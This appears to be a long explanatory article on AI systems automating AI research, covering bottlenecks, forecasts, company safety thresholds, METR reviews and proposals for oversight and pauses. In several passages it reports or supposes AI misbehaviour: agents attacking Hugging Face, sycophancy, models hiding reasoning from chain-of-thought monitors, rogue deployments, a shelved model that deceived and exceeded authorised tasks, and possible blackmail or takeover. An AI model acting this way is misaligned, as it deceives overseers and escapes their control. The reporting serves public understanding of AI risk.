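Sceptics of a rapid acceleration argue that once agents have sped up most of the work, the parts they can't speed up determine the pace. This could be true even if AI is good at research.

Computing power is the most obvious thing that could limit the loop's speed. OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Adding more AI systems as researchers would increase competition for the same chips, which they would need both to run and to test their ideas. A successful company can buy more chips with its revenue, but data centres take a long time to build and increasingly face local opposition. This opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

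Experiments also take time. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months, nine for research and three for the final training run. If agents did the research ten times as fast, a generation would take just under four months, and even instant research would leave the three months of training. More efficient software could shorten the training run, but laboratories have usually used such savings to train larger models. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so ten one-week experiments that must run in sequence take ten weeks however many researchers there are. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over all research.

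Progress may also be uneven across the parts of a system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose computing use comes from two necessary processes. If each process uses half of the computing and AI reduces one of them to zero, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. Further progress then has to come from the other process, which may be the one that agents are bad at improving. Some parts also have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Progress would then be rapid at first and slow down later.

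The spurt could also be limited to tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. Agents might then become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at choosing research problems or running a business. METR's measurements cover well-specified tasks, so they would look much the same whether the spurt was narrow or broad.

These arguments give good reasons to doubt the simple model's extreme results, but they don't show when a bottleneck will start to matter. According to the note for METR, none of them is backed by overwhelming evidence, and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't check that finding, because Anthropic redacted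 the analysis behind it.

### Forecasts for 2027

Several forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did before. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

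Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

Compounding requires each gain in ability to produce a larger gain in the next round. The faster pace METR measured doesn't establish this, because the company's staff and computing power were still growing. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that gains were not yet compounding on average, although a different estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse that result.

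The AI Futures Project's forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so it isn't independent confirmation of a rapid acceleration either. If much of that speed-up came from the late arrival of reasoning models, the forecast puts the acceleration too early. Forecasters have also expected too little acceleration. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

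The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A laboratory could do so by limiting its research agents' computing power, which would slow the loop even if every new model were a better researcher than the last.

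## Keeping control of a loop that builds new AI models

Slowing a laboratory's loop gives people more time to check each model before it helps to build the next one. How much that time is worth depends on how likely the loop is to end in disaster. The outcome that worries researchers most is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them and people can no longer stop or retrain them. The argument that a loop could lead there has five links:

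1. A model has a flaw that its makers do not see.
2. The model shapes the training or testing of its successor.
3. The flaw persists in the successor, or grows.
4. People's ability to check the models falls behind what the models can do.
5. By the time people notice the problem, they can no longer correct it.

Suppose each link has a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. One generation of models then has about a 3% chance of ending in a loss of control. If every new generation ran the same risk independently, the chance of at least one loss of control over ten generations would be about 27%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why a good case that one model is safe isn't enough to show that the loop is safe.

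### Flaws that nobody sees

There is good evidence for the first link. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its training taught the agents that attacked Hugging Face a rule without the principle behind it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), notes in *An Alien Mind* that those agents kept to a rule against manipulating people to gain access, yet did other things that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He regards this kind of failure to generalise as the fundamental challenge of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do the right thing by human standards.

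Both of those flaws were found, but a company has to argue from indirect evidence about flaws it hasn't found. Anthropic does this in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which considers it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Anthropic bases this on four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. From each argument, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

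Four moderately strong arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine several of them at once, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. For flaws that appear only in certain situations, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

A company could weaken this link by planting flaws in copies of a model and counting how many its own auditors find.

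### Models that shape their successors

The second link already holds to some degree. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in September. Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

Models also influence their successors more directly. As Pachocki explains, one of the two main ways to train a model to behave well is to reward actions that fit a written specification, and another AI model usually judges whether they do. If the judge misses some kind of bad behavior, the new model can learn it, even if neither model intends to deceive anyone.

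People could break this link by keeping flawed models away from training and testing, but they would first have to know which models are flawed. It would be more practical for people to grade a random sample of the judge's decisions, as the support assistant's company could do with 200 tickets a week. This would catch frequent errors more easily than rare ones.

### Whether a flaw grows

The evidence for the third link is mixed. Experiments have shown that one model's traits can pass to another, even through data that seem unrelated, but none followed a dangerous flaw through several generations of leading models. Anthropic says the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

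The key factor is how the flaw's frequency changes from one generation to the next. Suppose a model disobeys its operators in one task out of 10,000. After ten generations, the rate will be about one in 170 if it grows by 50% each generation, or about one in 10 million if it halves each time. Nobody has measured this rate of change well, and it may not be constant.

Pachocki gives a reason to expect flaws in alignment to grow. A model's thoughts may seem well aligned at first, but if training rewards it for reaching very hard goals, it can learn to distort them to justify whatever reaches the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. He also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement came from years of work by people, so it doesn't show that a loop left alone would correct its own flaws.

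A company could break this link the way it would correct drift, by running the same tests on every generation and returning to an earlier version if serious misbehavior becomes more common.

### Oversight that falls behind

Researchers have seen clear signs of the fourth link. OpenAI has mainly checked how its models behave by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI rewards the results of this reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the steps themselves, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad intention, and a monitor can look for one in the text.

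Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve harder problems without writing it out.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that measuring what models can do is also becoming harder. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have reached their ceiling. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before, and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Safeguards can also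 fail for a long time. Anthropic disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had an unnoticed gap for eleven months, though the gap had nothing to do with automated research.

The problem may be solvable. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity. A company could also avoid the problem without any new technique by refusing to train stronger models whenever its ability to monitor them gets worse, but that rule would be hard to keep while competitors kept training stronger models.

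### Whether people could regain control

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with the companies' consent. It examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that these would not have survived serious countermeasures.

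The July attack was consistent with that conclusion, since OpenAI was able to shut down the service the agents ran on after its first repair failed. But the attack required less capable models than those OpenAI released weeks later.

Pachocki expects agents to become capable of breaking into all but the most secure computer systems, and of getting people to help them through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. If so, past success at shutting agents down will be a poor guide to whether people can still do it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

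To break this link, people would have to keep something that agents can't reach, such as physical control of the computers' power supply. This works only if the agents have not already copied themselves elsewhere, so people would have to notice the problem early.

The second and fourth links have the strongest support, and the first has happened, but with less dangerous flaws. The third and fifth are the most uncertain, and people who disagree about the danger usually disagree about one of those two.

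### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect

Anthropic describes three possible futures.

| Scenario | What people do | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls, but today's AI spreads through the economy | Adapt to models about as capable as today's | Unlikely, since no ability it can measure has levelled off |
| Efficiency gains compound while people keep control of direction | Set research goals and judge the results | Probably where the world is heading |
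| AI systems build their own successors | Oversee and verify a laboratory that AI runs | Plausible if current trends continue |

Progress could stall if AI needs a new idea to develop research judgment, or if chips and electricity run short. If it doesn't stall, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Governments could use the same efficiency to watch whole populations.

Anthropic is least certain about how alignment would turn out in the third scenario. The models might solve problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Their flaws might also compound until people lose control. Anthropic says people may be unable to build the tools to tell which is happening. That makes the fourth link especially important, because a laboratory without those tools would have no reason to stop if the flaws were compounding.

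OpenAI also acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to" full recursive self-improvement with aligned models. In the same document, the company announces that it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says it is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI distinguishes this researcher, which would work under human supervision, from rapid recursive self-improvement, which the company does not necessarily want to pursue.

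Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he says that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Each leading laboratory could use that reasoning to justify continuing, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

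### Using AI to make AI safe

The main argument for continuing is that automated researchers could work on alignment as well as capabilities. Pachocki points out that past safety advances often came from general progress. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only when models began to reason in writing. He also argues that defending against dangerous AI systems will require powerful ones.

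Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this a circular argument, since it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. The argument isn't entirely circular, though, because the plan could work if models become good enough to help with alignment before they become dangerous, and if people can check their help.

The second condition looks harder to meet. Anthropic's agents seemed to succeed in their alignment experiment, but their method did not transfer cleanly when people tried it on production-scale models. If a flawed model proposed a subtly inadequate way to train its successor, there might be no safe way to try the proposal. Alignment research by AI systems would then be an example of the second link. Such research is much safer for narrow tasks whose results people can verify, such as finding a planted flaw, than for deciding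 whether the next model is ready.

### Those who would forbid it and those who doubt it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that full autonomy is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". On this view, no amount of testing would justify a closed loop that builds new models, because AI works much faster than the people who would have to stop it.

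Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid a support assistant from rewriting its own instructions about late parcels without approval. A workable ban would have to specify which changes it covers, for example by applying only to the training of models above a certain size.

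John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is more sceptical. He notes that for years developers have used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models train new ones have produced minor improvements without big creative leaps. He is right that AI assistance isn't new. His point about minor improvements is weaker now that agents do more of the research, although their poor results on whole projects still support it.

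### What researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the best account of how opinion varies among researchers. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

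Participants mostly agreed that AI would first become very good at programming, then take over parts of research, and finally run the whole cycle. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Participants disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did.

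Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for themselves. The most common reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Others thought companies need revenue too much to hold back their best models. Secret use would strengthen the fourth link, because outsiders can't check a model they don't know about.

The participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if anyone crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

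These numbers don't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found some invitees through publications on self-improvement and others through recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously. The interviews also took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The disagreement over red lines is still informative because the participants largely agreed that the risk was serious.

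### The limits that companies set for themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a largely voluntary framework that ties safety measures to what their models can do. The table gives Anthropic's July 2026 threshold, as described by Cotra, and the thresholds in the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks.

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
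| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research | An early warning, in METR's description |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" level | The model helps every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tighter security |
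| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Critical" level | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

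Some of these thresholds are based on what a model could do and others on how fast a company is progressing. A company can test a model's abilities before using it widely, but can measure a lasting acceleration only after several models have contributed to it. OpenAI's "Critical" level allows for this by including both kinds of evidence.

The thresholds are also set at very different levels. A company progressing at twice its old rate could cross Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. Each company measures its own progress and decides whether it has reached its threshold.

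Whether Anthropic has met its threshold can depend on small details of the rule's wording. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's main estimates imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The increase would be smaller under the rule if METR's baseline was slower than the rule's "fastest sustained rate", which it may have been. But the rule also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and it requires only that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's public figures don't prove it.

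Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release either. As Kahn notes, GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its framework, and the company began releasing it in early September.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its maker will change the threshold or otherwise disregard the crossing. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold applies. He would prefer that they honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because otherwise the commitment means little. Anthropic did change its threshold for automated research between its February and August risk reports. A revision can be justified when old tests stop working, but it is more convincing if a company makes it well before its models approach the threshold.

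### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated research. The first review, from May 2026, examined the company's February claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR found that the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In earlier METR research, people had struggled to answer such questions accurately.

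METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field also supported it.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had said in August that the speed-up was not yet twofold. Risk can still be low after the threshold is crossed, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, though a company that recognises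 the warning months late has less time to prepare.

The reviews gave the public better information, but Anthropic controls much of the evidence. METR based its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the published summary, which METR then approved.

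*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a lighter review of Anthropic's case on misalignment and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviews on these terms can expose a weak argument, as the May review did, but they are less likely to reveal a problem that the company missed or left out.

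### A release that people stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

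An acceptance gate could have made the same decision if someone had given it the right tests and a strict enough limit. But if there was pressure to release, the loop might have lowered the limit or kept adjusting the model until it passed. Here, people chose the standard, treated the failure as real and accepted the delay.

A model that customers never see can still write code, grade answers or design experiments for its successor, so refusing to release it doesn't by itself stop the loop. Deciding whether to let a model take part in research therefore matters at least as much as deciding whether to sell it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after shelving that model's predecessor. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

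### Tracking progress across companies

A company that follows its own rules can lose its lead to one that doesn't, so several proposals would apply to all leading developers. The simplest is to make them report how far they have automated their research. OpenAI supports a legal requirement to track this publicly, and says it will keep publishing its own figures even if the law doesn't require it.

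These figures would be most useful if companies used the same definitions, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI still count autonomous work differently. Mandatory reports would also have to cover unreleased models.

Publishing everything could help other developers speed up, which is Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. One answer is to show the details to a public authority instead. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Pachocki wants today's voluntary frameworks to become mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. That would address the problem of each company deciding whether it has crossed its own threshold, if the auditors could see the original data.

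### Why a pause is hard to check

Anthropic would like the world to be able to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. It expects that it would slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. One company could pause immediately, but that would mainly change which company is ahead.

A joint pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need to verify that the others had stopped, which Anthropic considers much harder than verifying an agreement on nuclear missiles. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and the same chips can train a model or serve customers. A company that secretly continued might gain a decisive lead.

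If a company had a million chips answering customers' questions and moved 50,000 of them to a secret training run, its buildings and electricity bill would look almost the same. To detect this, an inspector would have to know what the chips were computing, which companies have strong commercial reasons to keep private. Even a pause that a company honestly follows can be too narrow, as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra were.

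Countries have solved similar problems before. Anthropic cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles, but warns that such systems took decades to build. A less ambitious agreement could begin with the largest data centres, though it would miss small training runs. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a loop can achieve with little computing power. That question is unresolved, and disagreement over it is also why forecasts of the loop's speed differ.

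### Governments on human control

In November 2026, the British, American and Chinese governments made statements supporting human control of AI. Britain's was the most detailed. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office reports that Andy Burnham warned of a possible tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

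Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. As Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement.

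None of these statements specifies what human control of an improvement loop would require. It could mean that a person approves every new model, or only that someone can switch the loop off. A laboratory could meet the second standard while its models designed and tested their successors without review. An agreement would have to name the steps that need a person's approval, such as starting a large training run or letting a new model work on its successor, and give inspectors a way to check those steps.

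The United States and China have at least created a forum to discuss this. After an earlier summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Britain plans to pursue its compact during its 2027 G20 presidency.
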